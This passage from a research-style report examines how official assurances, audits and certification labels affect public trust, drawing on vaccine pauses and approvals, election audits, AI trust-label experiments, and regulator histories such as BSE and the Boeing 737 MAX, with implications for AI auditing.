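The approval appears to have persuaded people who had had one dose to get another, and discouraged some who had had none. Bailey and Wilson suggest that it may have settled the misgivings of half-vaccinated people, while others may have distrusted anything the government said about vaccines. Some may also have delayed while they reconsidered which brand to take.

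The estimates depend on a fragile projection. The model was trained on only 30 days of data and projected little more than two weeks. Its only comparison country was Britain, which was further along in its rollout and left a longer gap between doses. Without the British figures, the estimated increase in all doses falls from 36% to 20%.

The Delta variant is a larger problem and could explain both results. First doses had risen since July as Delta spread. Second doses of the two main vaccines were due three or four weeks after the first, so people who started in early August would have finished in late August or early September with or without FDA approval. A model trained on the previous month could underpredict these second doses, making the excess look like an effect of approval. If the rush for first doses was about to fade anyway, projecting its growth forward would set the expected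 number of first doses too high.

The 16% shortfall is therefore weak evidence that approval put anyone off. It is better evidence that approval did not lead many more people to get vaccinated, because some other cause would have had to keep even more people away at the same time. Instead, other events increased vaccinations. The Pentagon announced a vaccine requirement for troops within days of the approval, and some employers introduced their own. Some people therefore got a first dose because approval made it easier to compel them, and they may have been no more convinced than before that the vaccine was safe.

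### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine while they investigated six cases of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later. Critics thought the pause would frighten people away from all COVID vaccines, while defenders thought people would be reassured to see regulators act on a warning sign.

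Surveys found little change in overall willingness to get vaccinated after the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a Census Bureau survey repeated every two weeks and found no shift in the share of adults who were hesitant, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety and effectiveness. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* compared different people before and after the pause and followed the same people through it. Neither comparison showed more hesitancy, and some people who had been hesitant in early April were vaccinated by the end of the month.

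These averages combine people who trusted the CDC with people who did not, and the two groups differed. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, briefly told respondents about the clots and the pause, then asked how the information affected them. They asked only unvaccinated respondents about other vaccines.

| Effect people reported | Trust the CDC | Do not trust the CDC |
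| --- | --- | --- |
| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13% | 52% |
| More willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 44% | 13% |
| Less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 22% | 64% |

Both groups were judging the same decision, but visible caution seems to build trust mainly among people who already have some. Someone who thinks the CDC reports problems promptly can believe there were only six cases and see a pause over so few as a sign of high standards. Someone who thinks the CDC hides problems may take six admitted cases to mean there were many more.

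The size of the split is uncertain because only about 5% of the people who came across the survey agreed to take part, and many of those who said the pause had made them less willing may never have intended to get vaccinated. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) asked 557 unvaccinated people a similar question in a form less prone to exaggerating changes of mind. Nearly half had lost confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but about two-thirds reported no change in their confidence in COVID vaccines generally.

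Mishra and Dexter also found that the CDC's wording left many people overestimating the number of clot reports. The agency had acted over six cases, but its web page mentioned only "a small number of reports" of clots. When asked to guess the number, 47% of one group said 100 or more, as did 69% of a second group, which the researchers had limited to people with neutral or negative views of the vaccines. AI companies that describe a risk as "low" may be leaving people to guess in the same way, although they often have no reliable number to give.

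The vaccination records are harder to interpret. American vaccinations began to fall at about the time of the pause. In a Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, Kohler (2022) used a model of how new technologies spread to estimate how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause. Kohler concluded that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week, so that 11 million fewer people had received a vaccine by mid-June. The estimated reduction was similar for all brands.

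The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* gives a different explanation, that most of the people who were eager for a vaccine had already had one. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that people who wanted a vaccine soon were getting it much faster than skeptics were changing their minds. The two explanations differ on how many willing people were still unvaccinated in mid-April. If Kohler's model overestimated that number, it would have predicted too many vaccinations and wrongly attributed the shortfall to the pause. The surveys support the COVID States Project's explanation, because they should have shown a rise in hesitancy if the pause had put off 11 million people.

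Europe provides a better test because 19 countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for about a week in March 2021 over a similar clotting disorder, while nine continued using it. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared the change in uptake between the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. The data suggested that uptake had followed the same trend in both groups before the pause, so any gap that opened afterward was probably due to the pause.

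In the countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine, first-dose uptake of Covid vaccines was only about half a percentage point lower than it would have been without the pause, and uptake of both doses was 1.5 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Yet in a poll taken the month of the pause, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe. Many people evidently changed their opinion of that vaccine and still got vaccinated.

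With only 28 countries, the study could have missed a modest effect. People in the nine countries that did not pause also heard the news from their neighbors. Doses were scarce that spring, so when some people dropped out of the queue, others may have taken their doses. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but no adjustment can fully show how many people would have come if there had been enough vaccine for everyone. Still, these records offer little support for the fear that a short, well-explained pause would wreck a vaccination campaign.

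### Stated intentions and actual uptake

Surveys can overestimate or underestimate how many people will get vaccinated. The second paper by Kreps and colleagues cites Israel, where about 75% of people said they would get vaccinated but the first surge stalled at around 42%. That gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the population used to calculate the 42% seems to include children too young to be eligible. Underestimates are common too. *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* (Joi, 2026) describes research that followed 1.1 million people and found that many who had been hesitant later chose vaccination as evidence about the vaccines became available.

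People can also misjudge what would sway them. In the second conjoint experiment, offering $100 did not make people any more willing to get a hypothetical vaccine. But in a 2021 trial in Sweden, the economist Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group about $24, and official records showed that vaccination rose by about four percentage points. The results may differ because the conjoint experiment was in the United States, or because people choosing between hypothetical vaccines don't like to think that money would influence them. Payment may also give people who already half intend to get vaccinated a reason to make the appointment.

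Answering a survey takes little time and carries no risk, so people can use it to express a view of Trump, Biden or the CDC. An unvaccinated person who says that Biden's endorsement makes them less likely to get a vaccine may not have planned to get one anyway. Getting vaccinated takes more time and involves some risk, so it is better evidence of acceptance than a survey answer.

Vaccination uptake also has a limit as evidence, since it doesn't show why people got vaccinated. Governments rarely time approvals or pauses at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. The best design would randomly assign the assurance and then check official vaccination records, as the Swedish study did with payments instead of assurances. None of the studies of endorsements, candor or FDA approval described here did both.

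Even so, in both the experiments and the vaccination records, official assurances mainly influenced people who already favored vaccines or trusted the CDC. Full approval mattered most to people who already thought vaccines were safe, facts about boosters influenced people who had already had a vaccine, and the Johnson & Johnson pause reassured people who already trusted the CDC. These people are worth reaching because many of them delay, forget or have one remaining doubt. A company waiting for an official verdict before it adopts an AI system may be in a similar position.

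Another statement from a source people distrust seems to do little to persuade them, and a politician's endorsement can make things worse. This can happen even where trust in government is generally high. In Denmark, more than 80% of girls were fully vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, when the vaccine was introduced in 2009. Uptake fell steeply after news stories and a 2015 television documentary linked the vaccine to unexplained symptoms. Health professionals restated the evidence that it was safe, but this did not restore uptake, according to *Vaccination against HPV*. The Danish Health Authority then ran a new campaign with the country's medical association and cancer society. Uptake later recovered, but there was no comparison to show how much of the recovery was due to the new partners.

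## Experiments on audits, certification labels and AI oversight

When people distrust an agency, someone else can check its work and publish the findings. American election officials have long done this for a divided public through post-election audits. After many elections, they recount a small share of the ballots and compare the result with the original count. Researchers have tested which features of these audits reassure people, including Republicans who doubt that Joe Biden won in 2020. Experiments on AI have mostly tested labels on imaginary products, and they provide little evidence about the people who are hardest to convince.

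### What reassures people about an election audit

Just hearing about an audit seems to do little for voter confidence. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, told 2,000 Americans that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some respondents learned nothing else. Others also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, and some of these also read that the audit's count differed from the original by either 0.02% or 1%.

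Telling people that an audit had confirmed the election result did not raise their confidence. Also telling them the size of the discrepancy made them slightly more confident that the candidate with the most votes had won, and a discrepancy of 1% raised confidence about as much as one of 0.02%. The evidence for this gain is fragile, however. The study compared three messages on three measures of confidence, and only two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, both narrowly.

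The same respondents then took part in a conjoint experiment, choosing which of two counties had the more reliable election results. Posting the audit's results publicly raised confidence more than any other feature, and withholding them lowered it most. People also preferred an audit of 10% of the ballots to one of 1%. The number of errors the auditors found (0, 10 or 100) made no consistent difference.

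Election auditors can apparently admit small errors without losing much public trust. But they can also show that the errors did not affect the outcome, since 10 miscounted ballots cannot change a result that a candidate won by thousands. An AI auditor who finds 10 failures in 1,000 tests has no comparable margin, and even one rare failure could be dangerous.

Evidence is also easier to publish in elections than in AI audits. A Florida project that began in 2022 puts ballot images and audit results online, so a patient skeptic could count the images. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, describe its expansion to Osceola and Palm Beach counties. The evidence from an AI audit may include trade secrets or instructions for misuse, so an AI auditor may have to publish only conclusions. Summaries can still help. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election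 Confidence initial findings* reports that, in a survey of more than 6,000 Americans just before the 2024 election, pictures summarizing an audit raised confidence in elections in the place audited. The group advises election officials, so it has some interest in that result.

### Outside contractors and the Arizona review

Jaffe and colleagues found that, on average, people had more confidence in a county's election results when an outside contractor did the audit than when state or local officials did. Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. Republicans also had more faith in elections that a Republican had won, and Democrats had less. These two reactions canceled out, so the winner's party seemed irrelevant when all respondents were analyzed together.

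The researchers trace the disagreement over contractors to two reviews of the 2020 election. In Wisconsin, the Republican speaker of the State Assembly hired Michael Gableman, a former state supreme court justice, to lead the review. In Arizona, Republicans in the state Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a small Florida cybersecurity company, to review about 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. Biden had won the county by about 45,000 votes, and the county's own checks had found no problem with the count. Cyber Ninjas had no experience auditing elections, its chief executive had spread claims that the election was stolen, and Trump's supporters paid for most of the review.

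In September 2021 the company reported that its hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer. Trump still said the review had uncovered fraud, pointing to other parts of the report that questioned thousands of ballots. The count should have been unusually believable because it disappointed the people who paid for it, but Democrats were poorly placed to cite it as proof after attacking the company as partisan for months.

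The link between these reviews and the party split is an interpretation. The survey took place after both reviews, and there are no earlier figures for comparison. Republicans may prefer contractors simply because they distrust government officials.

Cyber Ninjas, which led the Arizona review, was a private auditor, but its work was political because of who had chosen and paid it. This complicates a common argument for private AI audits. Brundage and colleagues prefer them to direct government audits partly because spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. An AI auditor's reputation for independence may depend more on who appoints it than on whether it is private.

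Polls can obscure that distinction. Rasmussen Reports' *Election Integrity* said that most voters favored "Arizona-style" audits, based on a poll sponsored by The National Pulse, a conservative news site. The 56% in favor had agreed that ballots should be available for "bipartisan voter reviews", but only one party had commissioned the Arizona review.

### Confidence after the 2020 audits

Real audits did not persuade many Trump voters to trust the 2020 election results. Almost 95% of ballots that year were on paper that auditors could check, up from less than 80% in 2016, and states carried out more audits than ever before, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research (2021). The audits deserved more trust than they got, since *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that they supported the official result.

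The doubters seem to have become less certain. By 2023 the share of Republicans who said there was solid evidence that Biden had not legitimately won had fallen from 54% to 33%, while the share who said they had only a suspicion had doubled from 15% to 30%. Combined, the share who doubted his win fell only from 69% to 63%. The audits were one of many possible reasons for these changes.

People can also be right to doubt an audit. Free Speech For People's *New report finds post-election audits in most swing states provide scant evidence* (2025) examined seven states after the 2024 election and judged most of their audits insufficient, badly documented or late. The group campaigns for stricter election security, so it probably sets a high bar. Still, people who hear only that "an audit confirmed the result" can't tell how rigorous the audit was.

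### Certification labels on AI products

Few people will read an AI audit, so researchers have tested whether a certification label can stand in for one. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Respondents picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or screening job applicants, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about a label that companies can earn by passing an outside audit, then rated each again while imagining it had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

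Every participant saw the label, so the study had no comparison group. People who answer the same question twice may also guess what the researchers hope to find. The label was real, and the Swiss foundation that owns it partly funded the survey but had no role in the design or analysis.

Assigning the label at random makes for a better test, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that did this. The first two recruited people through social media and direct messages, mostly in Germany. Participants read about MyJob, an invented system that decides which job applicants get an interview. Some saw a simple label for trustworthy AI, and in the second experiment others saw a detailed version listing seven requirements drawn up by experts for the European Commission. The third experiment used a sample chosen to resemble the British population and added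 invented systems for university admissions, music and television.

The table shows each effect as a percentage of the rating scale's length. For the three newer experiments, "trust" means belief in the system's competence.

| Study | People | Comparison | Trust | Willingness to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | High-stakes use, after and before the label | +9 | +8 |
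| | | Low-stakes use, after and before the label | +7 | +5 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 | Simple label and no label | +16 | +18 |
| Second | 232 | Simple label and no label | +34 | +37 |
| | | Detailed label and no label | +44 | +41 |
| Third | 846 | Certified system and uncertified system | +13 | +11 |
| | | Uncertified system, with and without a certified rival | −5 | −5 |

Labels raised trust in every experiment, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The first two experiments by de Almeida and colleagues used the same simple label, the same invented system and similar recruits, yet the label's effect on trust was twice as large in the second. That difference is too large to be due to chance, and nothing in the design explains it. The third experiment had the most representative sample and the smallest gains in trust. Even those gains may overstate what a label adds, because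 the researchers told the comparison group that the system had not received one. A customer who had never heard of the label would have no reason to trust a system less for lacking it.

The studies also differ on where labels matter most. Labels raised Swiss respondents' trust more for high-stakes uses, while British respondents responded about equally to labels on hiring systems and on music recommendations.

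### The cost to systems without a label

In the British experiment, one group rated a certified system and an uncertified one, while the other group rated two uncertified systems. The first group rated the uncertified system as less competent than the second group did and was less willing to use it, so a label can hurt an equally good rival product.

Some loss of trust in unlabeled systems is reasonable. Suppose that 60 of every 100 systems are safe, that half of the systems have gone through a perfect audit, and that only those that passed have a label. Then 30 systems have the label, 20 failed the audit and 50 never had one. Only 30 of the 70 unlabeled systems are safe, so a customer's confidence in an unlabeled system should drop from 60% to 43%. That figure is an average across two groups, since 60% of the unaudited systems are safe and none of the failed ones are. Scharowski and colleagues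 point out that a voluntary label cannot distinguish the two. A public list of failures would let customers tell which systems had failed and which had never been audited.

People also care who did the checking. In the Swiss survey, 49% of respondents said the government should award a label, 37% a nongovernmental organization and 5% a company. A 2026 conference study of 3,002 people, which used an information experiment and a conjoint experiment, found that people thought better of firms that had audits but valued self-audits less than outside audits. The researchers appear to have published only an abstract, which gives no effect sizes or results by party. Their finding fits research from other industries, where auditing makes a company's claims more credible than self-reporting alone, according to Brundage and colleagues.

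### Governments, companies and international rules

Someone also has to write the rules that auditors apply. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Government authorship and international scope each made a difference of only about three points.

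Those small averages conceal disagreement between countries.

| Country | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
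| United States | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rule-makers where the state is less able to govern a complex technology, which would fit Brazil and South Africa. In China, some respondents may also have hesitated to tell a pollster that they would rather someone other than the government made the rules.

The American result seems to conflict with the survey by Sargent and colleagues, in which respondents preferred partnerships, including multinational ones. Those respondents also rated American dominance in AI as very important, so they may have liked partnerships because the United States could keep some control. A choice between national and international rules does not offer that compromise.

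People who distrusted their government supported AI regulation about as much as people who trusted it. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to regulate AI in a low-trust country. However, in American data from 2023, people who trusted the government more also supported regulation more. Left-right views made no difference to support for regulation or to the choice between governments and firms. But the researchers measured those views with questions on issues such as income equality and public ownership, and Americans who agree on those issues can still split by party over who is in the White House.

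The study also has limits as evidence about safety assurances. Respondents judged who should write rules rather than who should vouch for a particular system, and they could not choose an independent body. The main comparisons between groups do not show whether people who distrust the government would rather leave the rules to firms.

### Labels that raise undeserved trust

The Swiss label covered security, data protection, fair treatment of users and reliability, which meant steps such as keeping the service running. It did not measure how often an AI system was right, yet it raised trust in all six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, where a patient would presumably care most about accuracy. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

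An accurate label can therefore still mislead people. A chatbot could receive one for protecting its users' data, and people could take it as evidence that the chatbot would not help someone build a weapon. A more detailed label may not solve this. In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, listing the seven requirements raised trust further, but participants had no way to check whether the system met any of them.

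The researchers also did not vary the quality of the audit. In the third experiment, participants read that a panel of experts had verified the system for a specialist foundation, but nothing about how thorough the verification was. The experiments show that labels persuade people, but not that labels help them tell good systems from bad ones.

The quality of AI audits is uneven. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits had no independent outside auditor. They used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 different qualities, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% were concepts or proposals rather than completed audits, so the review reflects a young research field more than commercial practice. Older labels have similar problems. Scharowski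 and colleagues note that some products carry the CE mark without meeting the European requirements it is supposed to represent.

Finding out whether auditors tell the truth requires field tests, not surveys. Surveys could show whether people notice the difference between a good audit and a bad one, but the AI label studies did not measure this.

### An experiment with a contested auditor

The label studies did not test auditors who faced public opposition. The Swiss label came from a little-known foundation, the other labels were invented, and no politician had attacked any of them. The systems were tools for tasks such as hiring or recommending music, not the most advanced models. Participants saw labels on systems that had passed, but were never told that an auditor had rejected one. The researchers also did not report separate results for people who already distrusted AI companies or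 the government.

In a better experiment, researchers would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and first ask them how much they trust the government and AI companies. Everyone would then read about a powerful new model whose failure could harm people who do not use it. One group would see only the developer's assurance that the model is safe. For the other participants, the researchers would randomly vary four features.

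| Feature | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Auditor | Government institute; nonprofit evaluator; commercial firm |
| Quality of the audit | Full access and freedom to publish; company summaries and a company veto |
| Verdict | Approval; approval with published faults; refusal |
| Political attack on the auditor | None; by a Democrat; by a Republican |

The comparison between good and bad audits would be the most useful. If approval raised trust as much after a bad audit as after a good one, labels would make the public easier to mislead. If people did respond to quality, the next step would be to test whether a good audit still raised trust after an attack by a politician from their own party.

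Participants would then read that the same auditor had approved a second model. By Bayes' rule, skeptics who had seen the auditor refuse the first model should find this approval more believable. If they did not, publicizing refusals would be a less promising way to win over a low-trust public.

Using real organizations would make the experiment more realistic, but researchers could not honestly invent verdicts or attacks for them. They could use real reports and statements where these exist and fictional ones elsewhere, then tell participants at the end which were fictional.

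Testing whether a message moves one party more than the other would take a large sample. If about half of people would call the model safe, researchers would need about 3,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the message's effect, split evenly between the two parties and between seeing the message and not seeing it. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 12,500. The label studies, which had between 128 and 846 participants, did not test for differences between parties and could have detected only very large ones.

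Researchers should also interview the same people more than once. Clinton (2025), in *Contingent Confidence*, interviewed the same 6,000 voters before and after the 2024 presidential election to study how the outcome affected confidence in the count. An AI study could interview people before and after a change of president about a government auditor whose staff and methods stayed the same.

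## Four regulators whose assurances were doubted

The experiments on AI labels used certifiers whom nobody had attacked. But regulators of food, aircraft and vaccines have had to give assurances that much of the public doubted, and their histories show what governments have tried in response. British officials lost the public's trust over beef, and the US aviation regulator lost it over the Boeing 737 MAX, both after people had died. In the American vaccine cases, people mainly feared political interference, at the FDA in 2020 and on the CDC's advisory committee from 2025.

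### British beef and BSE

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. Over the next ten years, ministers and their advisers repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe. They relied on a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, which concluded in 1989 that the risk to humans was remote. The working party added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong, but officials repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning. Later that year the government banned the most infectious parts of the animal, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food, so its assurances now also depended on slaughterhouses removing those parts properly.

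People had grounds for doubt well before the government changed its position. In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested BSE could pass to other species. Within days the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beef burger in front of press cameras. His ministry was responsible for both food safety and farmers' interests, so he had a stake in beef being considered safe. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as clean. On March 20, 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. In all, 178 people in Britain have died of it.

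A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they had believed what they said about the risk. It also found that the agriculture ministry had not favored farmers over consumers. The mistake, in its view, was a campaign to reassure the public so that they would not overreact, which left people feeling betrayed when the news came. The inquiry urged governments to publish their advisers' reasoning and admit uncertainty. If the inquiry was right about the ministry, officials with a conflict of interest can lose public trust even when they don't act on it, because outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

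By then the government had dealt with the conflict. In April 2000, following a plan the nutritionist Philip James had drawn up three years earlier, it gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. Ministers appoint the agency's board, and it reports to Parliament through health ministers instead of agriculture ministers. The board debates policy in open meetings, and the law lets the agency publish its advice to ministers. Ministers can still reject that advice, but usually not in secret. In July 2003, for example, the board publicly advised that testing could replace a rule that kept cattle over 30 months old out of the food supply. Ministers moved more slowly, and the change took effect in late 2005.

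The agency's effect on public trust is hard to judge. British households bought noticeably less beef in 1996, but lower prices had helped purchases begin to recover by the following year, before the agency existed. In the agency's own surveys since 2020, between about two-thirds and four-fifths of people who know something about it have said they trust it to do its job. No comparable figure exists for the old ministry, and people who know about an agency may differ from those who do not.

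The agency's handling of a similar scare is a better sign. In its first years it told the public that BSE might in theory have infected sheep, that nobody had found the disease in British flocks, and that the agency was not advising people to stop eating lamb. There was no alarm on the scale of 1996. But the risk to sheep stayed theoretical, so the agency never had to announce that people had died after following its advice.

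Foreign governments also checked British beef and sometimes disagreed. The European Union banned British beef exports in March 1996 and lifted the ban in August 1999. France kept its own ban because its new food safety agency thought the risk was still too uncertain. The EU's scientific committee examined the French agency's arguments and unanimously rejected them. France lost in the European Court of Justice in 2001 and lifted its ban the following year. For three years, people in Britain and France heard opposite verdicts on the same beef, each from a scientific body their own government had created to restore trust.

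### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe to carry passengers. Boeing employees had done much of the checking. Under a system that Congress had encouraged, the company chose and paid staff who assessed parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. The system is practical because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check everything. But an employee who finds a fault may delay a project that their employer's profits depend on.

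Boeing had added software to the MAX that could automatically push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without making this clear to everyone at the FAA who needed to know, and pilots' manuals did not describe the software. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline crews would need.

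A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure but let the plane keep flying. An internal FAA analysis, which became public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day. The FAA said it was still airworthy, but the EU grounded it a day later, and the United States, where it is made, followed on March 13.

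The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once for each warning. The FAA published the proposed fix for public comment and required pilots to train in a simulator, and its head, a former airline pilot, flew the plane himself. In December 2020 Congress left much of the checking with Boeing, but gave the FAA the power to approve or reject the Boeing employees who would act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

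The larger change was among regulators abroad, who had mostly relied on the FAA's certificate and added limited checks of their own. This time, the EU and Canada examined the design themselves and flew their own tests. They cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA, but let pilots switch off a distracting warning that the FAA wanted left on. One would expect some disagreement over details from regulators who had really done the work. China accepted the design changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was about safety.

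Passengers returned to the MAX without a lasting boycott, although airlines offered to rebook people who did not want to fly on it. Their return is weak evidence of trust, because many passengers choose flights by price and time and may not know which plane they will be on. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that held the panel in place. The travel site Kayak then said that use of its filter for avoiding MAX planes had risen about fifteenfold. Some travelers evidently remembered the plane's earlier problems, though most people still flew on it. The foreign reviews could not have caught the missing bolts, because they had examined the plane's design and the bolts were left out by mistake in the factory.

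### The FDA's review of COVID vaccines in 2020

In the summer of 2020, the FDA promised to allow a COVID vaccine only if the evidence showed that the vaccine was safe and effective. No vaccine had finished its trials, so the agency was in effect asking the public to trust a future decision.

Many people feared that President Trump would force the FDA to approve a vaccine early to help him win the election on November 3. He had said a vaccine might be ready by then, and in August he accused people at the FDA of delaying treatments until after the vote. The agency had also damaged its own reputation. It authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID patients in March and withdrew the authorization in June. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly exaggerated the benefit of treating patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered, and apologized the next day. KFF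 found in September that 62% of adults were worried that political pressure would lead the FDA to rush a vaccine, including 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans.

Several groups responded within weeks, mostly without coordinating. Peter Marks, who oversaw vaccine reviews, had already said in August that he would resign if the agency approved a vaccine that was not shown to work. On September 8 the heads of nine vaccine makers pledged to apply for authorization only after a large trial had shown that a vaccine was safe and effective. By promising to wait, the companies gave up the chance to profit from an early approval. They had other motives too, since a rushed vaccine that failed could have ruined them.

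The FDA also committed itself in writing. In June it had said that a vaccine would have to prevent at least 50% of cases. In October it added that for an emergency authorization, at least half of trial participants should have been followed for two months or more after their last dose. The White House held up the new criteria for about two weeks, knowing that they would make an authorization before the election almost impossible. On October 6 the FDA included them in a document for its outside advisers, and the White House then let the formal version go ahead. Trump called the criteria a political hit job. People who doubted that the FDA could resist the president had now seen it do so, and they could check the trial results against the criteria when the results arrived.

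Those advisers met on October 22 to discuss standards, and again in December to vote on the first two vaccines. The FDA broadcast the meetings and published its own analysis of the trial data in advance. The committee backed the Pfizer vaccine by 17 votes to 4, with one abstention. Some of the opponents mainly objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom there was little data. But on December 11, the day of the authorization, news organizations reported that the White House chief of staff had told Hahn by phone to authorize the vaccine by the end of the day or resign. Hahn disputed this account. The evidence was already on record from the public meeting, so people could judge the decision without knowing what was said on the call.

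Several states, all led by Democrats, set up expert panels to review any vaccine that the FDA authorized. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, announced one in September. California did the same in October, and Washington, Oregon and Nevada joined it. In November, Trump responded by threatening not to send vaccine to New York until its governor approved. Critics warned that the panels could delay vaccination and teach people to distrust the FDA. The western states' panel endorsed the Pfizer vaccine two days after the federal authorization, and New York's endorsed it too. The panels caused hardly any delay, but a two-day review is mostly a check of other people's analysis.

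Willingness to be vaccinated rose during the same months. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would definitely or probably get a vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then rose to 60% in late November. The increase was 11 points among Democrats and six among Republicans. But between September and late November, Trump lost the election, and Pfizer and Moderna reported that their vaccines prevented more than 90% of cases. Either event could explain the increase, and the larger rise among Democrats would make sense if they had mainly feared Trump's influence. No survey isolated the effect of the state panels. First doses did not surge after the FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021, so any confidence the agency had regained in 2020 did not extend to most of the remaining skeptics.

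### The CDC's vaccine advisers since June 2025

ACIP has advised the CDC on vaccines since 1964. Before the committee voted, small groups of its members and outside specialists reviewed the research. The committee then used a published framework to weigh benefits against harms, costs and practical problems. Its recommendation was an assurance that a vaccine was safe and useful enough for a particular group of people.

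On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, accusing it of conflicts of interest and saying he wanted to restore public trust in vaccines. He named the first replacements two days later, and most of the medical profession doubts the new committee. He also removed representatives of medical societies from the groups that review research, on the grounds that the societies were special interests. The new members voted in September to make COVID vaccination an individual decision, and in December to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus.

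On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, bypassed even the new committee to make the most sweeping change, cutting the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. He acted on recommendations from the heads of three other federal agencies, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in Boston. President Trump had ordered a comparison with other countries' schedules. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) argued that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any peer nation, but CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* reported that the cuts had made the country an outlier among its peers.

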